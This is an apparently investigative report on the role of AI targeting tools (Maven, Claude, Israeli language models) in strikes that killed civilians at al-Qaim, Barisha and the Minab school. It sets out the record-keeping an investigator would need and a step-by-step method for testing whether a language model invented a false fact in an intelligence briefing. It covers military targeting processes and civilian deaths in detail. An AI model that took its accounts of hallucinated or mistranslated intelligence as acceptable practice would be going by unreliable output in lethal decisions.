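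The family received a two-line letter dated 29 January 2025 and signed by an Air Force general. According to the Independent article that Newswav republished, the general wished to "acknowledge and express condolences on the loss of your loved one", but did not explain the strike or explicitly accept responsibility for it. The annual report described a payment to the family as "under consideration", but Anmar al-Rawi said none had come by March 2026. The Iraqi Red Crescent had offered 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairs to the house.

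That month Airwars and The Independent asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson said a "comprehensive internal investigation" had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", and no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of likely civilian harm. The spokesperson also said the military had no way of knowing whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

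The first two answers are compatible only if the first means very little, since an investigator can truthfully report finding no indication of AI use in a file that has no place to record it. The second answer is also strange because the military's own annual report attributes the death to an air strike on al-Qaim during the night of 2–3 February, and it is hard to see which other American operation that could have been.

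Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, concluded from the reply that the military keeps no record that would let it trace the intelligence behind a target. She may well be right, but the records may also have existed somewhere the spokesperson couldn't see. The spokesperson represented the mission in Iraq and Syria, whereas Airwars reports that the 18th Airborne, based at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, was behind the strikes. The result for the al-Rawi family is the same either way, but the military needs to start keeping records if it has none, or give its investigators access to them if it does.

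AI's role in this strike therefore keeps the grade "inferred from circumstances". Moore's statement makes this a fairly good inference, but algorithms that help narrow down a list may not have proposed every item on it. An unnamed American official also said that aircraft hit a few "dynamic targets" that appeared as the mission began, and planners may have found those without the algorithms.

There is no public evidence that the AI made a mistake. Local people told Reuters that armed groups stored large amounts of weapons in the neighbourhood, so Maven may have correctly marked a weapons store, and al-Rawi may have died because he was standing near it. Maven may also have wrongly marked the car. The facts known so far fit both explanations, and they also fit a target chosen without Maven.

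### The Barisha strike, October 2019

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided a compound in north-western Syria where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of ISIS, was hiding. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a father of five, was going home from a day's work at an olive press. Two friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving him in their van, and their shortest route ran through the village of Barisha, a few hundred metres from the compound.

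Most American surveillance focused on the compound. As the van came through the village, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack.

The next minutes are unusually well documented because of the lawsuit behind NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). According to the military's report, troops saw the van at 11:26 p.m. near a crossroads where they had just fought other people. It turned towards the compound, where American soldiers were 344 metres ahead of it, and drove 165 metres before anyone tried to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour, the driver had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. The van kept going and the aircraft hit it. When the men ran, American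 forces fired on them again.

Both Qurmos died. The attack blew off Barakat's right hand and badly injured his left, and doctors later amputated part of his right arm.

The military's case that the men were fighters weakened over time. A defence official said in 2019 that, according to initial reports, the van had fired on American helicopters, but an internal email from 2020 said no one had fired from it. A pilot had taken secondary explosions as a sign that the van carried weapons, but the report could not establish what had exploded. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex explaining why the men counted as enemy fighters, "if the existing intelligence so supports". In March 2023 Central Command said it had no record that anyone had written one.

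Even so, in June 2020 the military judged the claim of civilian casualties "not credible". It questioned the truthfulness of NPR's sources but apparently never contacted Barakat. Ryan Goodman, a former legal adviser to the Pentagon, told NPR that the analysis focused on whether the troops acted reasonably given what they knew, and did not properly address whether they were wrong about who was in the van. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation but never released the results.

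None of this revealed the role of AI, which became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, almost seven years after the attack. AI's involvement is graded "reported by people with direct knowledge" because Manson's account draws on interviews with people inside the programme. Shabibi's later article relies on the book for Maven's role, so the two count as one source. A story in which a machine notices what people missed is also one that Maven's builders would enjoy telling. Manson tells a similar story about another raid, in which an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes, at a time when more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

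If the account is accurate, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. Soldiers judged whether the people inside were hostile based on the van's position and direction and its failure to stop within a few seconds. Larry Lewis, who has led several studies of civilian casualties for the Pentagon, regards Barisha as a case of misidentification, and the available evidence indicates that people, rather than Maven, made that error.

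A correct detection can still be a contributing cause. If nobody had noticed the van, the commander could not have ordered an attack on it at that moment. But at NPR's assumed speed, a van 344 metres away would have reached the soldiers in about 50 seconds, and they would presumably have seen it before then. They might have fired anyway, at closer range and with less time to think. Early warning should have helped the men in the van, because it gave the troops time to turn it back. At the same speed, the van took about 25 seconds to cover its first 165 metres on that road, and American forces made no use of that time.

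Airwars presents al-Rawi as apparently the first civilian whose death in an AI-assisted strike the United States has acknowledged. The two Qurmo cousins died more than four years earlier, and there is better evidence that AI played a part in their deaths. A count of official admissions would include al-Rawi but not the cousins, because the military still classes them as combatants.

### Five records that would settle the question

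For either strike, an investigator would need the software version, its inputs and their dates, the recommendation it displayed, the confidence score for that recommendation, and a record of what the reviewer did and when.

| Record | What it could show about al-Qaim | What it could show about Barisha |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Whether any Maven model processed imagery of the area, and how accurate that model was in desert towns | How often that model's vehicle detections were wrong in October 2019 |
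| Inputs with dates | How old the pictures of the street were when planners chose the target | Which aircraft's video contained the van, and from what minute |
| Recommendation shown | Whether the system marked the car, a building near it or nothing at all | Whether the screen indicated only a vehicle or suggested a threat |
| Confidence score | Whether planners relied on a doubtful detection | Whether the commander had any sign that the detection might be false |
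| Reviewer's action and time | Who confirmed the target, and after how long | How many seconds passed between the detection and the order to attack |

The records are much more useful together. A confidence score of 0.8 means little unless the investigator also knows which version of the model produced it, because another model might give the same picture 0.5. The investigator needs the original input to run the model again and see whether it repeats the mistake, though a language model may give a different answer to the same input. The reviewer's entry matters most when the software was right, as at Barisha, because it shows where the human judgement began.

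Logs also have to be preserved quickly. If a system deleted its logs after 90 days, the log for al-Qaim would have been lost while the task force was still reviewing the case. The military would have to preserve logs automatically for every strike, because it can't know at the time which strikes will lead to a claim.

Keeping these logs would not require a new stage in the process. If a person checks every step that involves AI, as Moore said, the software only has to store what that person saw and clicked. Storing the video would take more space. Intelligence agencies would also want tight control over who could see it, but a military investigator could still use the logs if they were classified.

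### What American rules require

The 2023 instruction on civilian harm doesn't require commands to record AI use, but it tells senior commanders to archive "relevant data" about strikes in time and in a form to support later assessments. A careful commander could take this to include Maven's logs, especially since the Department of Defense says one purpose of an assessment is to document the causes of harm. However, the duty applies only "to the greatest extent practicable", and a commander who archived only the coordinates and the type of bomb could claim to have met it. The shared database that the Army stopped funding would have been an obvious place to add a standard entry for AI.

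The instruction was still in use in August 2026, when the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) listed it as the governing procedure. (The Pentagon now uses "Department of War" as a secondary title.) In the report, the department accepts that three air strikes in Yemen in April 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243. Each entry lists the intelligence, imagery and public sources that assessors used, and none mentions targeting software. Moore had said a year earlier that AI was helping to find rocket launchers in Yemen, so the assessors had good reason to ask whether it was used in these strikes.

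The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). If the disclosure stays attached when a product moves into a target file, an investigator could at least answer the yes-or-no question that Central Command's spokesperson could not. The disclosure alone would not show the score or the reviewer's response. Dorsey argues in the same article that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in any of its strikes.

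The Pentagon's best-known AI policy, Directive 3000.09, centres on autonomous weapons rather than software that advises planners. Congress has required the department to report waivers of that directive within 30 days, but those notices concern types of weapon, so Maven's advice on a target wouldn't trigger one. The 2026 defence law also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, including their testing and documentation. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, the framework is due in June 2027, and assessments of major systems (those with at least 500 users a year) are due by January 2028. An investigator could use those assessments to learn how reliable a Maven model was in general, but not what it displayed on a given night.

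In the summer of 2026, lawmakers proposed to go further. A House version of the next defence bill would extend the directive to AI that supports or recommends decisions about using force, including target development and weapon choice, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". In the Senate, Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the Senate's efforts but found important gaps in the protection of civilians. The House measure, as the magazine describes it, leaves the Pentagon to write the guidelines, so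 it would not guarantee that units log what the software recommended. Kelly's provision would put a person in charge of each use of lethal force, but an investigator would still need a record of what that person had seen.

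## Tracing the error through the targeting chain: the Minab school strike

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab or any log of what Maven displayed beforehand. But since March 2026, officials, former officers and others familiar with the strike have described to reporters almost every step that left the school on an American list of military targets. Their accounts make Minab the best case for tracing an error from its origin to the deaths, though nearly all of these people spoke anonymously and most seem to have known only part of the story.

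### The morning of 28 February

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., according to a reconstruction by AP (2026). When the news reached Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, the school's staff started phoning parents to ask them to fetch their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country would close. Some pupils had parents in the Revolutionary Guard who worked at the naval base next door, and others came from ordinary local families. An Education Ministry spokesman said 264 pupils were enrolled.

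A satellite image from 10:23 shows the school still standing, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Accounts of when the missiles hit differ by more than half an hour. The provincial governor said around 10:45, but a teacher who survived remembered the first hit at about 11:16. In The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a father recalls arriving at about 11:20 and waiting at the front door when the attack began. The later time is more likely because the first social media posts appeared shortly after 11:30. Establishing the time of impact would help investigators identify the launch.

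The number of missiles is also in dispute. EconoTimes reports that the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, found that two cruise missiles hit the school. Airwars (2026) records at least two, which struck the school and the pharmacy beside it. The ministry spokesman spoke of three attacks, and the father heard three or four large explosions. The higher counts probably include other hits nearby, since AP found from satellite images that munitions had struck at least five buildings in the compound.

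Iran's foreign ministry called the attack a "double-tap", according to Middle East Eye. The term usually means a second strike timed to catch survivors and rescuers. Three people who were at the school put the gap between explosions at between a few seconds and just under a minute. A second cruise missile arriving that soon was almost certainly in the air before the first one hit, so nobody could have decided to fire it after seeing the first explosion. Planners could still have spaced the two in advance. A Red Crescent doctor's account implies a longer gap, in which staff had time to move children to a prayer room and call their parents.

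There is little doubt that the United States fired the missile. Eight munitions experts who reviewed a video for The Washington Post said it appeared to show a Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, striking a building near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. President Trump nevertheless suggested in March that Iran might have fired one, and in late June he said, "I don't think it was us." The closest to an official admission came on 19 May, when Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Airwars says, more cautiously, that the United States had correlated the attack with its strikes on the neighbouring base.

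The missiles hit the building that planners had chosen, so the error came before the launch. The UN mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", as AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports, and it rejected the idea that an attack on the base had damaged the school by accident. The finding doesn't mean that anyone knew the building was a school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, summarises it as the United States having "intentionally targeted a school building", which is easy to misread as saying that planners knew.

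### How many people died

Iranian figures for the dead rose from 40 on the day of the strike to 149 students the next day, and state media soon settled on 168. Some foreign reports gave higher numbers, including at least 175 in the Washington Post in March and 182 (168 children and 14 adults) in Cohen's July article for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Both cited Iranian state media.

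By then the county prosecutor in Minab had lowered the official toll. In April he announced 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. The early counts were bound to be unreliable because doctors could not at first identify about 40 per cent of the bodies. Governments seldom lower a toll that helps their case abroad, so the revised figure is more credible than the earlier one. Iran's football team still wore "#168" pins when it arrived at the World Cup.

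Airwars researchers looked for an independent source for each of the 156 names on the prosecutor's list, and at one stage had matched 152. The group now names 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the upper limit at 168. It estimates that between 95 and 111 people were injured. The UN mission also reports 157 dead, including 123 children. The two counts may not be independent, but 157 is the best-supported figure, and the search for the error doesn't depend on the exact death toll.

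### A school in the database of military sites

The school building used to be part of the naval base. The Washington Post and outside experts determined from satellite images that a wall had separated the two since 2015. New entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. These images are the firmest evidence in the chain because anyone can look at them. Amnesty International published a commercial satellite image from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, that shows people in front of the school and what looks like new paint on its walls. But AP found that the school still lay within the same walled compound as the base, which would have made it easier to mistake the whole site for a military one.

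Someone should have corrected the record around 2016, and then the building would not have belonged on a target list ten years later. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the American database of potential targets, in which each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for this entry was "probably" either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. Since this person was unsure, the responsible staff may also have been unsure that updating the entry was their job.

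The database also dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Iran's navy had never been a high priority for the agency, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea, according to The New York Times (2026). When Trump made that navy a main target of the war, planners needed records that few people had been maintaining.

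The sources disagree about how the building was listed in its entry. One person told The Washington Post that it was listed as a factory and an approved target, and another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. Later accounts describe a naval or Revolutionary Guard facility. The difference matters to an investigator because "naval facility" would have been accurate before 2015, which would make this a case of stale data, whereas "factory" may have been wrong from the start. Even "factory" may have an innocent explanation, because an Iranian news agency listed a furniture and appliance workshop among the complex's facilities. Most later reporting supports the stale data explanation.

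At least one person in American intelligence knew the site was a school. According to the Los Angeles Times, as relayed by The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and logged them in a digital tool, but the tool had no connection to the target database, and the information never reached commanders. An American official with knowledge of the inquiry separately told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago. The two reports agree on the essentials, though they may rest on the same source. A working link between the tool and the database would very probably have prevented the strike. Military experts told Albergotti that the target would have come off the list if anyone had identified it there as a school. The gap resembles the one behind the bombing of the Chinese embassy in 1999.

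The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that planners used seven-year-old imagery. The imagery's age doesn't fully explain the error, because pictures from 2019 would already have shown the wall, the separate entrances and the play area. The analyst who logged the changes that year may have been looking at similar pictures. Newer ones would have made the school easier to recognise, particularly with people in the yard, but the old ones were good enough for someone who examined them without assuming that the site was military. Albergotti's sources thought reviewers had little reason for doubt unless they compared new images with older ones.

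The Los Angeles Times also reported that analysts reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. We don't know what those reviews involved. If each reviewer relied on the existing label, the extra reviews would have added little, as in the embassy case. One reviewer who checked sources outside the file could have caught the error.

The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of protected places such as schools and hospitals, which should catch a bad entry in the target database. Wes Bryant, a former chief of harm assessments at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the center's work on updating the lists stopped after Hegseth cut its staff. Bryant, one of the few people to speak about this under his own name, also said that the lists were well known to be out of date while he worked there, so the problem predated the cuts. Nobody has said publicly whether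 the school was ever on a no-strike list.

### From the database to the first day's strikes

The United States had been making war plans and target lists for Iran for decades. Three people who know the vetting process told The Washington Post that some older targets may not have been vetted again because of the speed and scale of the campaign. Planners added hundreds more locations in the weeks before the attack. The newspaper's sources did not know whether the school was one of the added locations, or who approved it.

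Much of the remaining reporting on vetting describes usual practice. According to Albergotti, people review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. There is also an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, and a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder says it remains unclear whether anyone asked for it. Usual practice is weak evidence of what officers did that week, when they were preparing an unusually large number of strikes. A fresh vetting would have saved the school only if the vetters had used newer sources than those already in the file.

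According to CNN, some databases carried warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. If commanders had held back every target with such a warning until someone checked it against current images, they would probably have removed the school from the list, but the campaign would have begun later or with fewer targets.

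This report also bears on whether the software made an error at all, which depends on whether it presented the stale record as current. If Maven displayed the warning beside its recommendation, people saw the warning and overrode it. But if the warning stayed in the underlying database and officers saw only a recommended target, the software presented a doubtful record as reliable. No published account establishes which happened, and an investigator should check the logs for this first.

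The account of Maven's role in the choice of the school comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September 2026, which drew on people involved in the Pentagon's review. According to EconoTimes, those people said that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. With Maven, compiling lists of proposed targets took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier conflicts.

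The Washington Post reported in March that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, gave them precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. The New York Times reported the same day that officers at Central Command had created the school's coordinates from outdated DIA data, in a passage reproduced by the data blog FlowingData (2026). Both reports could be true if the officers were working in Maven at the time. If they worked out the coordinates separately, at least one person handled this target by hand and had a chance to look at it.

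Planners might have chosen the building even without Maven. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the facility had not already been on a target list, and warned against leaping to the conclusion that AI was involved. But most of the deaths depended on the timing. Iran was sending its pupils home that morning, so a strike a day later would probably have hit an almost empty school. Even if the building was already on a list, Maven's ranking of it may have affected when it was struck, and therefore whether children were inside.

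Even without Maven, officers ranking targets by hand might well have chosen to strike a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz on the first day, given the priority on Iran's navy. The hours Maven saved on compiling the list matter only if someone would have used them to check the entries. There is good testimony that Maven recommended the site, but weaker grounds for believing that the deaths would not have happened without it. But the people who reviewed the case reportedly count overreliance on AI among the causes, and they have seen evidence that the public hasn't.

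The same Bloomberg investigation reported that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Their assessment was perhaps the late check most likely to work, because they look for civilians near a target rather than checking whether the target file is in order. Reuters found the school in an Iranian business directory, as Albergotti mentions. A specialist who consulted only the outdated no-strike list might have missed it, but one who searched the internet for schools in Minab would have had a good chance of finding it.

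### Human error or overreliance on AI

The most confident denial that AI was to blame came from Albergotti in Semafor on 18 March, less than three weeks after the strike. He blamed the analysts behind the target lists, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake and that most of the military's AI helped with unknown or moving targets rather than fixed sites already on a list. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign.

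Bloomberg's sources were better placed because they had taken part in the Pentagon's review. They also spoke six months later, long after investigators had interviewed the service members involved. In March, officials had told The New York Times only that the inquiry had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. But people inside an inquiry can have their own motives. Blaming overreliance on a machine reflects less badly on Central Command than saying that its commanders ignored warnings, and less badly on the DIA than saying that it left a school in its database for ten years.

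The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly describe different links in the chain. Semafor's sources explain how the false record was created, and everything reported since supports them. No one has suggested that an algorithm originally put the building on the list. Bloomberg's sources describe a later step, in which software recommended the site and staff trusted the recommendation. Albergotti's headline, "Humans — not AI", goes further than his evidence, which mostly concerns how the record went wrong. He also warns in the article that reviewers might not keep up with AI that compiles targets faster than ever.

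CNN's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's, because an officer who trusts Maven too much believes the target is good, while a commander who bypasses a warning about old intelligence has been told it might not be. Both accounts can be true if they concern different people. Senior commanders may have waived the warnings for a whole class of targets, leaving staff lower down with only Maven's list to go by. But if the same officers saw both the warning and the recommendation, "overreliance on AI" would understate their fault.

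The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is less clear. It was part of the American version of Maven at the time. The Decoder states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, but CSIS gives about the same figure for Maven as a whole, so The Decoder may have attributed the entire platform's output to Claude. According to The New York Times, Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti says it quickly scans and summarises documents. None of these accounts connects Claude with the file on the school.

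### Would more AI have caught it?

Albergotti believes that AI could have prevented the disaster by examining satellite imagery more closely or simply searching the internet. Some targeting experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times similarly suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon has since announced an AI agent initiative along these lines.

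The idea is sensible, but the military already had some of the technology. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who noticed an anomaly could send the target to computer-vision software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. The sources did not know whether anyone had done so in this case. The arrangement is flawed because the software was the tool best able to detect a change, yet it was used only after a person had noticed one.

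Running change-detection software on every target would have helped, though perhaps less than it seems. The software would show a wall, new gates and a play area if it compared a recent picture with one from before 2015, but with a 2019 baseline it would miss the wall, which was already there. The most conspicuous recent changes Amnesty International found were inside the base, where the Guard had extended walls, added gates and probably built two new guard posts. A program that flagged changes without identifying what had changed could have made the whole site look more military. And if image recognition still made mistakes as often as Maven's did in the older Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, reviewers would get many false alarms.

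Checking each target against a public map or directory looks more promising, because a specific warning such as "There is a school at these coordinates" is much harder to ignore than a notice that the data are old, especially if hundreds of other targets carry the same notice. It also doesn't need much AI. If a person spent ten minutes searching for each of the first day's 1,000 targets, the work would take about 167 hours, or one working day for 20 people. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war, so at least one of them had time for this check.

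The commanders' reported conduct is a bigger problem for the claim. They already had a warning that applied to this target, and they went ahead. Another flag would have reached the same people under the same pressure. A flag that removed the target from the list until a named person cleared it would have been more useful, but that is a rule about who may approve a strike, which the Pentagon could have applied to the old warnings without new software.

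Retired Air Force lieutenant general Jack Shanahan, who led the military AI program Project Maven in its early days, told The Washington Post that "feeding current and accurate data into your model is your biggest challenge". A better model with access to the 2019 note might well have found the school. If that model had been connected only to the target database, it would have had the same false entry and might have recommended the building with a more persuasive justification.

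### The inquiry

Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which also pointed to US responsibility. On 11 March The New York Times reported the preliminary finding that a targeting mistake had caused the strike. On 27 March the UN Human Rights Council held an urgent debate on the attack, for which the UN's human rights chief recorded a message (OHCHR, *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk*, 2026).

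The Pentagon gave the formal inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April. It then went to Central Command for review, which is awkward because that command's officers had prepared the target. A US official told Cohen that the delay occurred because the case needed further examination, as the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

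By early July, DIA analysts had not begun the usual third stage of the damage assessment, a review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. The official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace this stage, and that agencies with a role in the strike should stay out. That is a fair reason to exclude the DIA, which maintained the database in question, but it doesn't explain why Central Command "locked down" the interviews with service members. Only a handful of officers could read this material, which might have helped others avoid a similar mistake while the bombing continued. One source said that the Pentagon was in "damage control". The White House had been furious the year before when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

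Pressure from Congress grew over the summer, and on 13 July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Some two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, told AP that Congress had not received enough information. Trump said that month that old intelligence or an American mistake was a "possible" explanation, but he also said, without offering evidence, that the pictures of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated".

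In a report published on 17 September, the UN mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The report, which also covers abuses by the Iranian government, draws on interviews with 73 people and on satellite images, photographs and video. According to AP, the mission had asked the United States in June for information and meetings but received no answer. The mission could establish where the missiles landed and who died, but it had no American records to show why planners had chosen the building.

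On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date by the 26th. Two days later Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told colleagues the findings would not be published until after the elections of 3 November, although officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth said that the investigation was continuing and that the results would come out in due course, according to RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026), published on 20 October. After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Pentagon had admitted its mistake in less than three weeks. By early December 2026, more than nine months after Minab, it had still not announced a release. The senators had asked only for an unclassified account, which may leave out what Maven showed the officers who approved the target.

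## Testing whether a language model produced the error

The outdated record behind the Minab strike stayed in a database for about ten years, and anyone with access could have looked it up. A language model's error is harder to trace because the model generates new text for each query. A false sentence in a briefing may exist nowhere else, and the same question may produce a correct answer an hour later. Investigators therefore need a test that works even when the error doesn't recur.

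### How a false fact gets into a briefing

Suppose an analyst gives a model a dozen reports about a warehouse and asks for a one-paragraph summary. In one report, from two years ago, an informant thought militia rockets might have passed through the building. According to another, the owner is Yusuf Haddad, who rents the building to a furniture dealer. A third is about the arrest of a different Yusuf Haddad, a militia quartermaster. The rest include a translated phone call and descriptions of lorries arriving at night.

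The model might add a detail that is in none of the reports, such as a visit by a rocket engineer on 9 May. It might confuse the two people named Haddad and state that a quartermaster owns the warehouse. It might misinterpret a slang word in the phone call and report a delivery of cushions as a delivery of explosives. It might leave out the date and the informant's doubt, and state that the militia stores rockets there. Or it might get every fact right but still infer from the lorries that the building is a military depot, which the reports don't establish.

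A reviewer can catch the engineer's visit by searching the file for 9 May and finding nothing. The missing doubt is harder to catch, because a reviewer who looks up the source will see that it mentions rockets and may not read further. A reviewer can't detect either mistake from the summary alone, since a model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones.

### Translation and slang in Israeli intelligence

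The most specific testimony about such errors comes from an Israeli intelligence officer who spoke to the Associated Press for its February 2025 investigation of American-made AI in Israel's wars. In Arabic, the word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade also means "payment". Software once chose the wrong meaning, and the person verifying the translation missed the mistake at first, but the officer happened to be there and caught it. He said the error could otherwise have put people on target lists for talking about payments. His account is somewhat less alarming than Khlaaf's version, in which the word is "payload" and people were put on a list before anyone noticed.

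The case still reflects poorly on the Israeli military's rule that an Arabic speaker must check translations, because someone did check this one and the correction still depended on who else was in the room.

The same officer caught the spreadsheet listing exam students in Gaza. He told the Associated Press that the files containing it had no other incriminating evidence. The investigation doesn't identify the software that attached the spreadsheet, and a language model may not have been involved.

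Mednick and colleagues found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI rose in March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level shortly before the Hamas attack of October 2023. One officer described using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to search intercepted text for people giving each other directions. Analysts could then work out a location by checking the directions against the military's own systems. A mistranslated street name could lead an analyst to identify the wrong building, although nobody has reported such a case.

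Israel has also been building its own language model, because the commercial ones it tried could process formal Arabic but not spoken dialects. Unit 8200, its electronic intelligence unit, trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from surveillance of Palestinians, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. Training was still going on in the second half of 2024, and the reporters couldn't establish whether the military had deployed the model. Some staff of the Israeli company AI21 Labs worked on the project as reservists. Ori Goshen, a co-founder of the company, said such a tool could answer whether two people had ever met, but he conceded that language models' answers often make no sense. If the model invented a "yes" to that question, it would falsely link two people without any document to support the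 link.

Smaller models in the unit already translate conversations into Hebrew for commanders in the West Bank who don't know Arabic and so can't notice a mistranslated slang word themselves. The commanders mainly use the material to choose people for arrest, according to +972 Magazine, so the usual harm from an error is detention rather than death. The military replied that professionals lead a rigorous process to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

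Other accounts point to slang as a weakness. In a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, two former senior military leaders described an internal audit in which some Arabic-language systems failed to understand key slang. Al-Quds (2025), a Palestinian newspaper, relays a report in which officers said a military chatbot sometimes missed modern slang and had to be corrected by colleagues who knew the dialects. These reports may rely on some of the same anonymous officers. The audit is stronger evidence than one officer's memory, though, because somebody set out to measure the problem.

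### The test, step by step

An investigator should first recover the full prompt (including any instructions the software added without showing them to the user), the documents given to the model, the exact model version, and its settings. The settings include temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

Small differences in these inputs can change the output a lot. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, had a small model play rival countries in a war game and scored how far each country escalated. They added fewer than 50 words to prompts of about 1,800 words, asking the model to consider ways of de-escalating, and the average score fell by 57 per cent. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero cut the score by 48 per cent. An investigator who retypes a question from memory and leaves the settings at their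 defaults is therefore not testing the system the analyst used.

Investigators can't always begin this step. A former senior official told the Washington Post that reports to senior Israeli commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an analyst or from AI. Someone investigating a strike based on such a report wouldn't know there was a prompt to look for.

The next step is to break the output into single statements and compare each with its source. A statement may match the source, contradict it, go beyond it or have no source at all. A translated call should be checked against the recording because the transcript may contain the error. Dates and expressions of doubt need a separate check because they can be wrong or missing in a sentence that is otherwise accurate.

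A statement with no source may be a hallucination, or an analyst might have added it afterwards. An investigator can tell which by checking the model's saved output. If the output wasn't saved, the investigator has to try to get the model to produce the statement again.

The test takes many runs. If a model makes a mistake in a share *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing the mistake at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the model makes the mistake in one run in ten, a single re-run has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and the investigator needs 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If the model makes it in one run in fifty, the investigator needs 149. Even after 100 runs without the mistake, the error rate could still be about 3 per cent.

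If the log contains the false sentence, re-runs without the error don't rule out the model as the source. They do help show how likely the error was. Ordinary testing should have found an error that recurs in 40 of 100 runs before anyone relied on the system, but an error that never recurs would have been much harder to anticipate. If the original output is lost, a repeated error shows that the model could have written the false sentence, but not that it did.

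Re-runs can also help to find the cause. In the warehouse example, the investigator could remove the arrest report and run the prompt another 100 times. If the summaries no longer mention the quartermaster, the model was probably merging the two Haddads. The investigator could test the phone call in the same way, by replacing the machine translation with a human one.

Finally, the investigator has to find out whether the false statement reached the people who made the decision in time to affect it. The mistranslated grenade part passes every earlier stage of the test, but the officer stopped the error before it put anyone on a list.

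### The football match that never took place

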